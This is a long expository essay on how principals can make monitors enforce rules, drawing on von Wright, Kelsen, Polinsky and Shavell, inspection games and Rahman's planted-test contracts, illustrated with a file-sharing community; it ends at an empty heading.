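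If the manager had merely carried a message from the head, the assistant would have been under the head's order. It is less clear what happens when the manager has their own authority. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed such arrangements in the chapter *Norms of Higher Order* of *Norm and Action* (1963). For him, a higher-order norm is about issuing or cancelling another norm. He describes chains of subordination in which one authority orders or permits a second to issue norms to a third, and so on. Removing links from either end of such a chain still leaves a chain, but removing one from the middle breaks it, as happens when the manager forgets.

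Von Wright says that lower authorities in an unbroken chain "transmit" the will of the highest authority. They cannot contradict its will if their permissions to issue norms are rights that it protects from interference. Von Wright's later paper *Norms of higher order* (1983) likewise describes such norms as "transmitting the will" of a higher authority through a lower one to the subjects. He reserves "delegation of power" for permissions, because someone with a power must be free not to use it. An authority can combine the two. For example, city magistrates might be required to issue some traffic regulations but be free to decide the speed limits. A principal could similarly require a monitor to set rules on file quality and let it decide the details.

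Tracing a rule back to the highest authority doesn't show that anyone enforces it. According to von Wright, calling a norm "valid" can mean either that it is in force or that a higher norm permitted someone to issue it. He thinks legal philosophers often confused the two, and that Hans Kelsen, in his early period, put too little weight on whether law is effective. A norm can also be in force although a higher authority forbade it. If the operator bans monitors from charging members a joining fee and one charges it anyway, members might keep paying until the operator stops that monitor.

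Boella and van der Torre deal with the same problem in virtual communities, where community-wide policies can apply to the policies that members set for their own resources. In *Local vs Global Policies and Centralized vs Decentralized Control in Virtual Communities* (2004), they require these local policies to be consistent with the community's. They later applied this approach to documents in *Security Policies for Sharing Knowledge in Virtual Communities* (2006).

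Suppose a community requires every provider to forbid files larger than one gigabyte on its server. A provider could post a notice of the ban and then ignore every large file. Boella and van der Torre argue that this should not count as compliance, because the provider isn't enforcing the ban. They therefore translate "the provider must oblige users to do x" into a duty to count ¬x as a violation and sanction it, which is the same kind of duty that the file-sharing monitor has. One can repeat the translation for hierarchies with more levels.

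Under this translated duty, the community wants the provider to react to ¬x, and the provider is the one that treats the user as a violator. The duty does not imply that the community itself wants x from the user. To have its own claim on users, the community has to address a rule to them directly, as it might with a ban on revealing passwords.

The translation works well for a principal that cares about enforcement, but the provider's duty arises only when a user breaks the rule. If nobody stores a large file, a provider that never issued a ban has done nothing wrong, and the community won't discover the omission until someone fills the server. A principal that also wants subjects to know the rule in advance should require the provider to announce the rule as well as enforce it.

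Promising users access has the same weakness. In Boella and van der Torre's sense, a user is entitled to a resource if the community obliges the provider to permit access, regardless of the provider's own policy. But the provider can still refuse and accept the community's sanction, as it would if it suspected the user of being a hacker. The user would then have grounds for complaint but still lack access to the resource.

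### Are laws addressed to officials?

Kelsen argued in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that a genuine legal norm directs officials to apply a sanction under certain conditions. On this view, the rule against theft is an instruction to punish thieves, and "do not steal" is a secondary norm derived from it. In the file-sharing community, (¬x, s) would be the genuine norm, and (⊤, x) would be dispensable.

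Critics object that this loses the citizen's duty. If we delete (⊤, x) and run the procedure before anyone has acted, it produces no obligation to share. The member learns only what the monitor ought to do in a certain case. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that the law's main function is to guide people outside the courts, and that punishment is for when this fails. He also pointed out that a fine and a tax can both require someone to pay money after doing something, though only the fine implies that they shouldn't have done it.

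In reply, Kelsen defines a person's legal duty as doing the opposite of whatever would make them liable to a sanction. The monitor must fine a member for not sharing, so the member has a duty to share. The member has this duty even if the monitor is lazy and the member knows it, so the duty doesn't depend on whether anyone expects a fine.

The definition recovers the duty if we already know which payments are sanctions. Suppose the monitor must charge five euros to anyone who downloads more than a hundred files a month. If the charge is a fine, members have a duty to download less, but if it is a price, the operator may be glad when they download more. The condition and requirement are the same in both cases. We can distinguish a fine from a price using Boella and van der Torre's six-part obligation, because it includes the operator's wish that members behave in a certain way and the operator's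 decision to count the opposite as a violation.

Kelsen's definition also applies to the officials. An inspector has a legal duty to fine passengers only if a second norm directs a second official to punish inspectors who don't. That official's duty depends on a third norm in the same way.

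## How large must a monitor's penalty be?

In Kelsen's sense, an inspector has a legal duty to inspect if another official must punish the inspector for neglecting it. The inspector may still do better by neglecting the duty if the penalty is small or unlikely. In the file-sharing community, suppose a member gains 10 a week by not sharing and pays a fine of 40 if the monitor catches it. Each check uses time and bandwidth worth 3 to the monitor, who loses 30 if the operator proves that a check was skipped. Assume also that everyone cares only about average gains and losses, and obeys when obeying and disobeying are equally good for them.

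The member keeps its gain of 10 even if it is fined, so it shares only if the average fine is at least 10. With a fine of 40, the monitor must catch it with a probability of at least 10/40, or 0.25, which it can do by checking each member at random about one week in four. A monitor that skips a check saves 3 but risks a penalty of 30, so it does the work if the operator discovers and punishes neglect with a probability of at least 3/30, or 0.1.

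The penalty for skipping a check must be at least the cost of checking divided by the chance that a skipped check is punished. If checking costs 3 units and the operator can prove only one skipped check in a hundred, the penalty must be at least 300 units.

### The price of silence

Now suppose the monitor checks a member, finds that it isn't sharing, and considers taking a bribe to hide this. If the operator exposes one hidden violation in ten, the monitor expects to lose 3 on average by staying silent. The member would pay up to 40 for that silence if the bribe carried no risk, so any bribe between 3 and 40 leaves them both better off. The penalty that was just large enough to make the monitor check is therefore much too small to make it report what it finds.

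The operator can make bribery riskier by charging the member its original fine whenever a hidden violation comes to light. Let f be the member's fine, F the monitor's penalty, q the probability of exposure and b the bribe. The member will pay if b + qf < f, and the monitor will accept if b > qF. Some bribe satisfies both conditions exactly when

q(f + F) < f.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) derives a more general version of this condition. The left side is what the pair can expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is the fine they avoid. The size of the bribe doesn't matter, because the monitor receives whatever the member pays. With a fine of 40 and a penalty of 30, bribery stops being profitable only when q is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. If the operator can expose at most one hidden violation in ten, it needs a penalty of 360, which is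 twelve times the penalty that was enough to prevent idleness.

Bribery weakens deterrence but does not end it. With q at 0.1, the bribe can now be anything from 3 to 36, so if the monitor and the member split the gain from their deal equally, they settle on 19.5. The member also bears a one-in-ten risk of the fine, so it loses an average of 23.5 each time it is caught, instead of 40. If it is caught one week in four, it loses about 5.9 a week, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it stops sharing. The same corrupt monitor could still make members share by catching them with a probability of at least 0.43, because members would then rather share than keep paying bribes.

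Some profitable bribes will fail for lack of trust. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a monitor can take the money and then threaten to report the offender anyway, and that an offender can threaten to expose a monitor who has accepted a bribe. Each may also misjudge what the other will pay or accept. They can remove the monitor's threat by destroying the evidence or handing it to the offender. An operator can make that harder by recording every check in a log that the monitor cannot delete, so that an offender who pays once can't be sure the monitor won't demand more.

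### Heavy fines and honest monitors

A standard argument in the economics of law, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Gary Becker, favours large fines and infrequent checks. A fine of 40 with a check one week in four deters the member as much as a fine of 10 with a check every week, and requires a quarter of the checking.

Bribery complicates this argument. If the fine is 10 and checking is certain, the member gains only 10 from the monitor's silence, so a q of 10/40, or 0.25, is enough to make bribery unprofitable. The table below compares several fines, each with just enough checking to make members share when the monitor is honest.

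| Member's fine | Chance of a check each week | Weekly cost of checks per member | Exposure needed if the monitor's penalty is 30 | Monitor's penalty needed if exposure is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 90 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 180 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 900 |

Heavier fines on members therefore make monitors harder to keep honest. The members need fewer checks, but the operator has to watch the monitor more closely or threaten it with a larger penalty.

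Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless recommend the largest fine that offenders can pay. In their model, a larger fine leads offenders to pay larger bribes, which also deter them. This recommendation suits a principal that wants to deter offenses cheaply and can tolerate some bribery. A principal that also relies on the monitor's reports, perhaps to decide which members to trust with more access, has a stronger reason to keep fines low.

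### A job worth keeping

A penalty of 360 can't be enforced in full against a monitor that has only 50 to lose. In the file-sharing community, a monitor that can leave and rejoin under a new name may have almost nothing to lose. The principal can change this by giving the monitor something valuable that it can later take away.

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974) suggested doing this through wages, by paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere so that they would lose income if dismissed for corruption. Suppose the file-sharing monitor expects to keep its post for another 50 weeks. If the operator pays it 7.2 a week more than it could earn elsewhere, dismissal costs it 360, which is just enough to stop bribery when q is 0.1.

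The threat of dismissal weakens as the monitor approaches the end of its term. With ten weeks left, dismissal would cost it only 72, and taking bribes would be profitable again. A pension that the monitor forfeits for misconduct solves this problem, because the loss stays large until the last day. Johnsen and Marcus (2020) apply this theory to American state and local police in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*.

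The principal can recover some of the cost of high wages by charging an entrance fee or requiring a deposit. A recruit who expects to earn an extra 360 should be willing to pay up to 360 for the post, but many honest candidates won't have the money. A principal that can sell the post again also has a motive to dismiss good monitors on false charges, so monitors need some protection.

Paying officials to stay honest is a much older idea than the theory. *Corruption and Development* (Bardhan 1997) describes an extra allowance for district magistrates in imperial China called "money to nourish honesty". Bardhan also reports that Singapore has paid its officials more than they could earn in the private sector, with a great deal of success. He warns that governments that cut public spending to reform their economies may lower officials' real wages, which gives officials more reason to take bribes.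 But he also cites work by Timothy Besley and John McLaren in which a tax authority sometimes does better to tolerate corrupt collectors than to pay wages high enough to keep them honest.

### A share of the fine

Becker and Stigler also considered giving enforcers a share of what they recover from offenders. A monitor that earns a reward r for each violation it reports loses that reward when it stays silent, so bribery pays only if q(f + F) < f − r. With the original fine and penalty and a q of 0.1, the left side is 7, so the reward must be at least 33, or more than four-fifths of the fine, to end bribery.

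Rewards also give the monitor a reason to falsely accuse members who do share, which Polinsky and Shavell call framing. Suppose the operator discovers one false report in ten, takes back the reward and imposes the penalty of 30. The monitor then expects to gain 0.9r − 3 from a false report, which is positive if r is above about 3.3. Any reward small enough to prevent framing is therefore far too small to prevent bribery, and a reward between 3.3 and 33 prevents neither.

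The operator can close this gap by detecting both kinds of abuse more often. If it exposes bribes and false reports with a probability of 0.35, a reward of 16 makes both unprofitable. Without the reward, it would need to expose bribes with a probability of 0.57, so a moderate reward is useful alongside supervision, though a poor substitute for it.

A monitor that can profit from false reports may instead demand payment for not making them. With a reward of 33 and a q of 0.1, it expects to gain about 27 by framing an innocent member, who expects to lose 36, so both would prefer that the member pay the monitor an amount between the two. Extortion weakens deterrence because people who obey the rule have to pay too. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, offenders face an average loss of $1,000 and innocent people face one of $200, so breaking the rule costs only $800 more than keeping it.

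Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish extortion. If framing people is profitable, a monitor that can't extort payment will frame the victim instead, which is worse for the victim. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this conclusion may not hold if framing takes effort, since punishing extortion would then make it less worthwhile to set up false cases. It may also not hold if victims can't tell a real threat from a bluff, because some of the monitors they pay would never have framed them. Punishing false reports is a safer policy because it removes the threat that makes extortion work.

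In their model, the best reward is either the largest that doesn't encourage framing or the smallest that ends bribery. In one example, where the fine for the offence is $10,000, the best reward is only $638, which prevents framing but leaves offenders paying bribes of about $7,500. If enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600. This ends bribery, but innocent people whom enforcers could frame now pay $9,386 to avoid it.

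Polinsky and Shavell list further problems with rewards. Enforcers may waste effort competing to catch the same offenders, and they may neglect work that earns them no personal credit, such as helping a colleague with an investigation. Polinsky and Shavell think these problems help explain why states make little use of rewards, apart from better chances of promotion.

A monitor that earns money only by catching offenders also earns nothing in a community without offenders. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic analysis of enforcers who earn a reward for each detection, argues that intensive monitoring may be impossible to sustain because enforcers foresee that strong deterrence will reduce their income. If the file-sharing monitor receives 16 for each offender it catches and each check costs it 3, checking is profitable only when more than 3 members in 16 aren't sharing. The operator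 must also penalize skipped checks to get everyone to share.

### When a stiffer penalty backfires

In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) study how rewards and penalties affect the behaviour that a monitor is supposed to control. In their model, an inspector monitors pollution from a factory. The regulator can't observe how hard the inspector works or whether the inspector reports everything. As Bardhan explains, the regulator sets the inspector's share of the fines, a penalty for an inspector who underreports, and an extra penalty for a factory that pays a bribe. The factory then chooses how much to pollute while the inspector chooses how closely to look. If the inspector discovers the true level of pollution, the inspector and the factory may bargain over a bribe.

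Mookherjee and Png show that a small increase in the inspector's reward or penalty won't stop bribery, because the inspector demands a larger bribe to make up for the lost reward or the greater risk. Bribery ends only when the increase is large enough to push the inspector's demand above what the factory is willing to pay.

The file-sharing figures show the same pattern. In the table below, the member's fine is 40, q is 0.1, and the monitor and the member again split the gain equally. The last column gives the bribe minus the average penalty the monitor risks by taking it.

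| Monitor's terms | Bribe | Monitor's gain from catching an offender |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 30, no reward | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Penalty of 60, no reward | 21 | 15 |
| Penalty of 30, reward of 10 | 24.5 | 21.5 |

Doubling the penalty raises the bribe a little but makes catching offenders less profitable for the monitor. In Mookherjee and Png's model, a stiffer penalty therefore gives the inspector less reason to look, so the factory may pollute more. A reward raises both the bribe and the monitor's profit. A small increase in the reward therefore reduces pollution in the model, because the factory has to pay more when caught and the inspector has more reason to look.

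This result applies to inspectors who look for violations only because they profit from finding them. A penalty for skipped checks, like the file-sharing operator's, would give the monitor another reason to look and so reduce the danger. But if an operator punishes bribery a little more and can't tell whether its monitor is checking, fewer members may well share files.

The regulator can make bribes smaller by raising the penalty for paying them and lowering the penalty for taking them. The factory is then willing to pay less, and the inspector doesn't need to demand as much. Bardhan notes that this reverses the usual practice of punishing the giver less severely than the taker. He also suggests judging rewards by the harm the rule is meant to prevent. For example, a government that pays customs officers to enforce import controls should look at the market price of the controlled goods.

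Mookherjee and Png find that tolerating bribes is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors to look for pollution, and conclude that society should eliminate corruption. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion assumes fines can be as large as necessary. Their own model limits fines to what people can pay, and its best policy sometimes leaves bribery in place. Limited fines are the more realistic assumption for most principals, since few monitors could pay an unlimited fine.

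### Leaving nothing to gain from a side deal

Another approach is to set everyone's pay so that the monitor and the subject have no reason to make a deal. Jean Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) gives the example of a production engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the principal how many are faulty. If the principal could observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, it could pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer would then gain nothing by lying, so the principal could trust the report and base the worker's pay on it.

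This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker gains from a favourable report and the engineer loses nothing by giving one, so even a small favour will buy it. Tirole shows that if the principal can't observe anything about quality for itself, the engineer is useless and the principal would do better not to hire one.

The principal does better if it can observe some result that depends on the worker's effort, because it can then tie the engineer's pay to that result. Similarly, the file-sharing operator could pay its monitor according to how many of the community's downloads succeed. If the monitor excuses members who don't share, downloads fail and its pay falls.

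In the extreme case, the monitor pays the operator a fixed sum and keeps everything the community earns. The monitor then pays for any favour it does a member. But it also loses money through bad luck, such as a network failure that has nothing to do with its work. Tirole's argument that this arrangement costs the principal nothing holds only if the monitor doesn't mind risk. Most people do, and will want extra pay to accept it.

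Tirole thinks that most hidden payments are not made in money. He cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and were unreliable sources of information about them. A penalty that exceeds any bribe a worker could afford may still be too small to stop a foreman from protecting workers he sees every day.

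Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, and Tirole thinks this is partly why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Keeping relationships short conflicts with the case for high wages, since a monitor with a long career ahead has the most to lose from dismissal. The operator can get much of the benefit of both by keeping the same monitor for years but regularly changing which members it checks.

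### Why not threaten ruin?

If the operator can expose only a few hidden violations, the formula seems to imply an enormous penalty. Real employers rarely rely on one. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz, Lang and colleagues ask why firms spend so much to detect dishonest employees when the simplest theories predict minimal monitoring and large penalties. The explanations they find most plausible are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. Both are also consistent with firms paying premium wages.

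The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made the classic argument against severity in his eighteenth-century book *Of Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity. People fear even a small punishment if it is inevitable, but the hope of escape weakens their fear of a large one, especially when they have seen others go free. If Beccaria is right, a monitor may ignore a one-in-ten chance of losing 360, even though its average loss would be 36.

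The bribery condition gives a reason to make punishment more certain rather than more severe, even if monitors weigh only expected losses. With a fine of 40 for the member and a penalty of 30 for the monitor, doubling the probability q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the pair's expected loss from 7 to 14. Doubling the monitor's penalty raises it only to 10, because the member's expected fine stays the same.

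Severe penalties are also harder to impose, so raising a penalty may not increase the monitor's average loss from skipping a check. Suppose the operator discovers one skipped check in five, but is willing to impose the penalty of 30 only half the time. The monitor's average loss is then 3, just enough to keep it working. If the operator doubles the penalty to 60 but then imposes it only a quarter of the time, the average loss is still 3.

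Beccaria also warns that very severe punishments lead people to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first. Suppose the operator takes 360 from any monitor that skips a check. A monitor that has skipped one can admit it and lose 360, or falsify its records with a one-in-ten chance of exposure and lose an average of 36, so it will falsify them. If the penalty is instead 30 for skipping a check and 360 for falsifying records, the monitor loses less on average by admitting that it skipped the check.

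## How can a principal find out that a monitor has neglected its duty?

A penalty for neglect is useful only if the operator can prove neglect. Proving this is hardest when every member shares, because an idle monitor then files the same reports as a diligent one.

Paying a monitor for particular reports doesn't give it a reason to check. David Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can make that report without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

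Ann could pay only for mismatches that Bob can prove, and the operator could likewise pay its monitor for every proven violation. The monitor then has a reason to look for violations, but only while there are some to find.

### The inspection game

Suppose the operator pays the monitor 15 for each violation it finds and has no other way to reward or punish it. As before, a member gains 10 by not sharing and pays 40 if caught, and a check costs the monitor 3. Assume the monitor takes no bribes and makes no false accusations. The member and the monitor choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

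| | Monitor checks | Monitor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Member doesn't share | Member −30, monitor 12 | Member 10, monitor 0 |
| Member shares | Member 0, monitor −3 | Member 0, monitor 0 |

In every cell of this table, either the monitor or the member would gain by switching. If the monitor always checks, the member shares. The monitor then finds nothing and stops checking, so the member stops sharing, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

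Let c be the probability of a check and v the probability of a violation. The member gets 10 − 40c on average by not sharing and 0 by sharing, which are equal when c is 10/40, or a quarter. The monitor gets 15v − 3 on average by checking and 0 by not checking, which are equal when v is 3/15, or a fifth.

If the operator doubles the fine to 80, the member's condition becomes 10 − 80c = 0, so the probability of checking, c, halves to an eighth. The monitor's condition stays the same, so members still violate the rule a fifth of the time.

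The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He argued that many scholars treat an opponent's behavior like the weather, as something that doesn't respond to what others do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint. Police, for example, enforce speed limits less when drivers slow down. In his model, a higher penalty for speeding makes the police enforce the limit less often and leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged. Rewarding people for obeying the law has the same effect.

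As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review that found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because poor data could produce the same finding even if penalties worked.

He advises anyone who wants fewer violations to change the monitor's payoffs. In the file-sharing community, raising the reward from 15 to 30 would cut the violation rate from a fifth to a tenth, and so would halving the cost of a check. But large rewards tempt monitors to make false accusations and may have other side effects. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models a police officer who divides their time between patrols and investigations. Strengthening the officer's incentives reduces crime up to a point, then increases it.

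### Do heavier fines really change nothing?

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result depends on the order of moves. If the enforcer can choose a policy first and stick to it, penalties do affect behaviour. For example, if the operator announces that the monitor will check each member 30% of the time, a fine of 30 is too small to make members share, but a fine of 40 is enough.

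In the games studied in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to an announced rate of checking does better than in the equilibrium without commitment. This result holds for inspectors who lose something when people break the rules, but the file-sharing monitor loses nothing. If it kept a promise to check a quarter of the time and everyone shared, it would spend an average of 0.75 per member each week and earn nothing, so it would rather announce the rate and skip the checks. The operator therefore has to make the monitor keep to the announced rate, which again requires a way to detect skipped checks.

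Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argued that the result holds only when people face a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small. Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties didn't affect offenders' choices. In *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002), Franckx tried to settle the dispute with a model in which people choose among several levels of compliance. He found that small changes in fines don't affect how often people choose each level, but large changes can affect which levels they choose from.

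Suppose a member can also share half its files, which gains it 6 and carries a fine of 20. The fine for sharing nothing is 30, and the monitor earns 15 for catching either offence. In equilibrium, the monitor checks a third of the time and members share either everything or nothing. If the operator raises the fine for sharing nothing to 32, the only effect is that the monitor checks less often. If the operator raises it to 40, members still violate the rule a fifth of the time, but they do so by sharing half their files instead of none.

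Other critics questioned whether a single encounter between two players was a good model of policing. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argued for modeling it as a repeated game. Repetition could greatly affect a monitor's behavior, since it might keep checking in a quiet week to preserve a reputation for vigilance.

The game also assumes that people work out one another's incentives correctly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Some participants could steal 5 points from another player, and others could pay 5 points to inspect them and receive 10 for catching a thief. Each group played 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points and 15 with a fine of 25, in either order. In equilibrium, people would steal half the time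 under both fines, and inspectors would inspect 83% of the time under the smaller fine and 20% under the larger.

In the experiment, the larger fine reduced both inspections and theft. Inspections fell less than the theory predicts, so theft became less profitable. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for everyone to adjust, and Tsebelis himself accepted that heavier penalties could work in the short run. A principal can therefore expect a larger fine to deter some wrongdoing, but also to make its monitors inspect less often.

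*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy others who are doing better, rather than calculating what to do. Chance eventually leaves everyone in each group behaving the same way. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are either heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. It is most likely to take over when penalties are in between.

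When inspectors are very scarce in these simulations, the size of the penalty no longer matters, and the result depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is too rare at the start to make inspection profitable, everyone ends up a criminal. This is probably because inspectors stop looking while there is little to find, and once they have all stopped, there is no active inspector left for the others to copy. A real principal can order inspections to resume, but first it has to notice that they have stopped.

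### Taking money from the till

Rahman's solution is for Ann to create some of the mismatches herself by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. If Bob doesn't count the money, he doesn't know which report will get him paid.

The same idea works when the monitor watches another person. In Rahman's main example, Robinson is supposed to check whether Friday is working. The principal usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him to shirk, and keeps these instructions secret from Robinson. The principal pays Robinson if his report matches the instruction, and pays Friday if Friday was told to work and Robinson, having been told to check, reports that he did.

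Suppose Friday is told to work nine times in ten, and that checking takes Robinson effort worth 1. The principal pays Robinson 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking. A wrong report earns nothing.

- If Robinson checks, he earns an average of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves him 1 after his effort.
- If he doesn't check and always reports work, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.
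- If he doesn't check and always reports shirking, he earns 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Robinson therefore loses nothing by checking honestly, and if all the payments were slightly higher, checking would be strictly better for him. The payments depend on how often Friday shirks. If the principal tells Friday to shirk only once in a hundred times, it has to pay Robinson 100 for catching him.

This is why Rahman speaks of "virtual" enforcement. The principal would like Friday always to work and Robinson never to have to check, but Friday would shirk if he knew that nobody ever checked. The principal can get as close to this ideal as it likes by making both the checks and the shirking rarer, provided it can keep raising the payments. A limit on the payments therefore limits how rare the tests can be. Under this contract, a principal that can pay Robinson at most 20 has to tell Friday to shirk at least one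 time in twenty.

By Rahman's general theorem, a principal can approach a desired pattern of behaviour in this way, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if every departure from that pattern would change the probabilities of the reports or other signals under some combination of actions. The principal may need to call for that combination only occasionally.

Departures from monitoring don't have to be detectable in the same way. Suppose Robinson replaces the proper check with a shortcut that leaves the probabilities of his reports unchanged, whatever Friday does. The shortcut catches Friday just as well, so the principal can let Robinson use it. Robinson might then find a shortcut for the shortcut, though this can't go on forever because he has only finitely many options. But the theorem covers only what the reports reveal about Friday, so a file-sharing operator might still object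 if its monitor's shortcut involved reading members' private files.

The contract requires a lot of the principal. The principal must give instructions that Robinson can discover only by checking, and must tie his pay to them. It must also commit itself to the contract, and others must be able to verify the instructions afterwards. Otherwise, it could save money by falsely claiming that Robinson's report was wrong. The file-sharing operator could deal with this by leaving a sealed list of its tests with a third party before the checks begin.

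No payment to Robinson can help if his checks can't reveal the violation. In another of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson, so the principal can't keep Friday working however it pays the two of them. Similarly, a monitor that looks only at file names can't detect a file-sharing member who offers noise under the names of films.

Organizations already use such tests. Rahman notes that the American airport security agency has added images of bombs to inspectors' screens and smuggled weapons past them. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, some of the images workers had to assess were of known quality. Police departments in New York and Oakland dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

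### How many violations to plant

The file-sharing operator can use a simpler version of this contract. It secretly asks some members to stop sharing for a week, exempts them from the fine, and penalizes the monitor by 30 for each of these members that the monitor reports as sharing. If a monitor skips a check and reports that the member is sharing, the chance of exposing it equals the fraction of checks in which the operator has planted a violation. With a penalty of 30, that chance has to be at least 0.1, as before, so the operator must plant violations in at least a tenth of the checks.

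Suppose a monitor checks 50 of a community's 200 members each week, and the operator wants 5 of those checks to be of planted violations. If the operator chooses whom the monitor checks, it has to ask only 5 members to stop sharing. If the monitor chooses at random, the operator has to ask 20 of the 200 to get 5 on average, because it can't know which members the monitor will pick.

A monitor could pass all these tests without looking by reporting every member as a violator. Ann avoids this problem by paying Bob nothing when he reports a mismatch on an ordinary night. Similarly, the operator can include some accounts that it knows are sharing and penalize the monitor for accusing them.

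A diligent monitor may also miss some violations by accident. If it misses a fifth of violations even when it checks, checking reduces its expected penalty only from 30t to 6t, so the operator needs to plant violations in an eighth of the checks. A single miss is then poor evidence of neglect. A diligent monitor will also lose an average of 0.75 per check through honest mistakes, so the operator may have to raise its pay to keep it in the job.

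### When the monitor passes for the wrong reasons

The calculation assumes that the monitor can't recognize a test without doing the work. Suppose all the operator's test accounts date from the same day, and the monitor can spot half of them from the membership list. It can report those and skip every other check. The operator then has to plant violations in a fifth of the checks to have enough tests that the monitor can't spot. Planting more tests doesn't help if the monitor can spot all of them.

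Members may also warn the monitor. Rahman calls this a notable weakness of his contracts, since Friday could tell Robinson what his instruction was. Not talking is an equilibrium for them, and a different payment scheme can discourage Friday from telling the truth, but with only these two agents the principal can't stop Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker lets the principal design payments that deter such deals.

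In the file-sharing community, a monitor that knew all 5 tests could skip 50 checks and save 150 a week, so it could afford to pay well for the list. If even one of the 5 members reveals its instruction, the monitor knows that only 4 of the other 49 checks are tests. That is about 8%, too few to make checking worthwhile. The operator should therefore plant more violations than the minimum, or use its own accounts so that no member knows about the tests.

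A monitor can also do all its checks and then protect particular offenders. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a principal who relies on a monitor that may face retaliation for reporting. A planted violator who accepts being reported doesn't test whether the monitor would give in to pressure, so some planted violators also have to make threats and offer bribes. Rahman cites police departments that set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to sell them protection.

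Planted violations can also do harm. Friday produces nothing while he shirks, and files become harder to get when members stop sharing them on instruction. Ann can put her money back in the till, but a weapon that testers smuggle onto an aircraft is dangerous if they lose track of it. An image of a bomb on a screen is much safer, but it tests only whether the inspector is watching the screen, not whether anyone would search the bag.

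Rahman suggests that the principal can avoid the loss by asking Friday to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks. Robinson then has to report the colour. The operator could similarly ask a few members to add a harmless file with an unusual name and expect the monitor to report it. A report would show that the monitor looked, but not that it would recognize a violation, so this check works best alongside more realistic tests.

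### Re-checking and comparing reports

The operator can also repeat some of the monitor's checks instead of planting violations. This exposes a skipped check only if the member was violating the rule, because a monitor that guesses "sharing" is right whenever the member is complying. If the operator re-checks a proportion s of the members and a proportion v are violating the rule, the chance of exposing a skipped check is sv. If v is 0.2, the operator has to re-check half the members to reach the required 0.1. If v is 0.02, re-checking every member gives a chance of only 0.02.

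The operator could also have a second monitor check the same members and penalize both monitors when their reports differ. Rahman compares his contract with a related idea from the economists Cremer and McLean, who use the connection between people's private information to discourage lying. If two people always know the same thing, conflicting reports prove that one of them lied. In the file-sharing community, a diligent second monitor exposes an idle one whenever there is a violation. But if both are idle, they can avoid the penalty by always reporting that everyone is sharing.

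| Method | Chance of exposing a skipped check if a fifth of members violate | Chance if one in fifty violates |
|---|---|---|
| Violations planted in a tenth of checks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator re-checks a tenth of members | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Diligent second monitor checks every member | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Idle second monitor reports on every member | 0 | 0 |

The figures for planted violations count only the tests, so they don't depend on how many members break the rules on their own. This makes planting the best of these methods for a well-behaved community. Re-checks, however, can reveal kinds of violation that the operator hadn't thought to plant.

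Re-checks and comparisons work much better if the monitor has to report something it can't easily guess, such as how many files each member offers. A re-check can then expose an idle monitor even when every member is sharing. If guesses almost always fail, re-checking a tenth of the members is about enough to keep the monitor working. To pass a comparison, two idle monitors would have to agree on a false number for every member. The operator has to allow for honest reports to differ, since members may add or remove files between checks.

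### Working out what nobody saw

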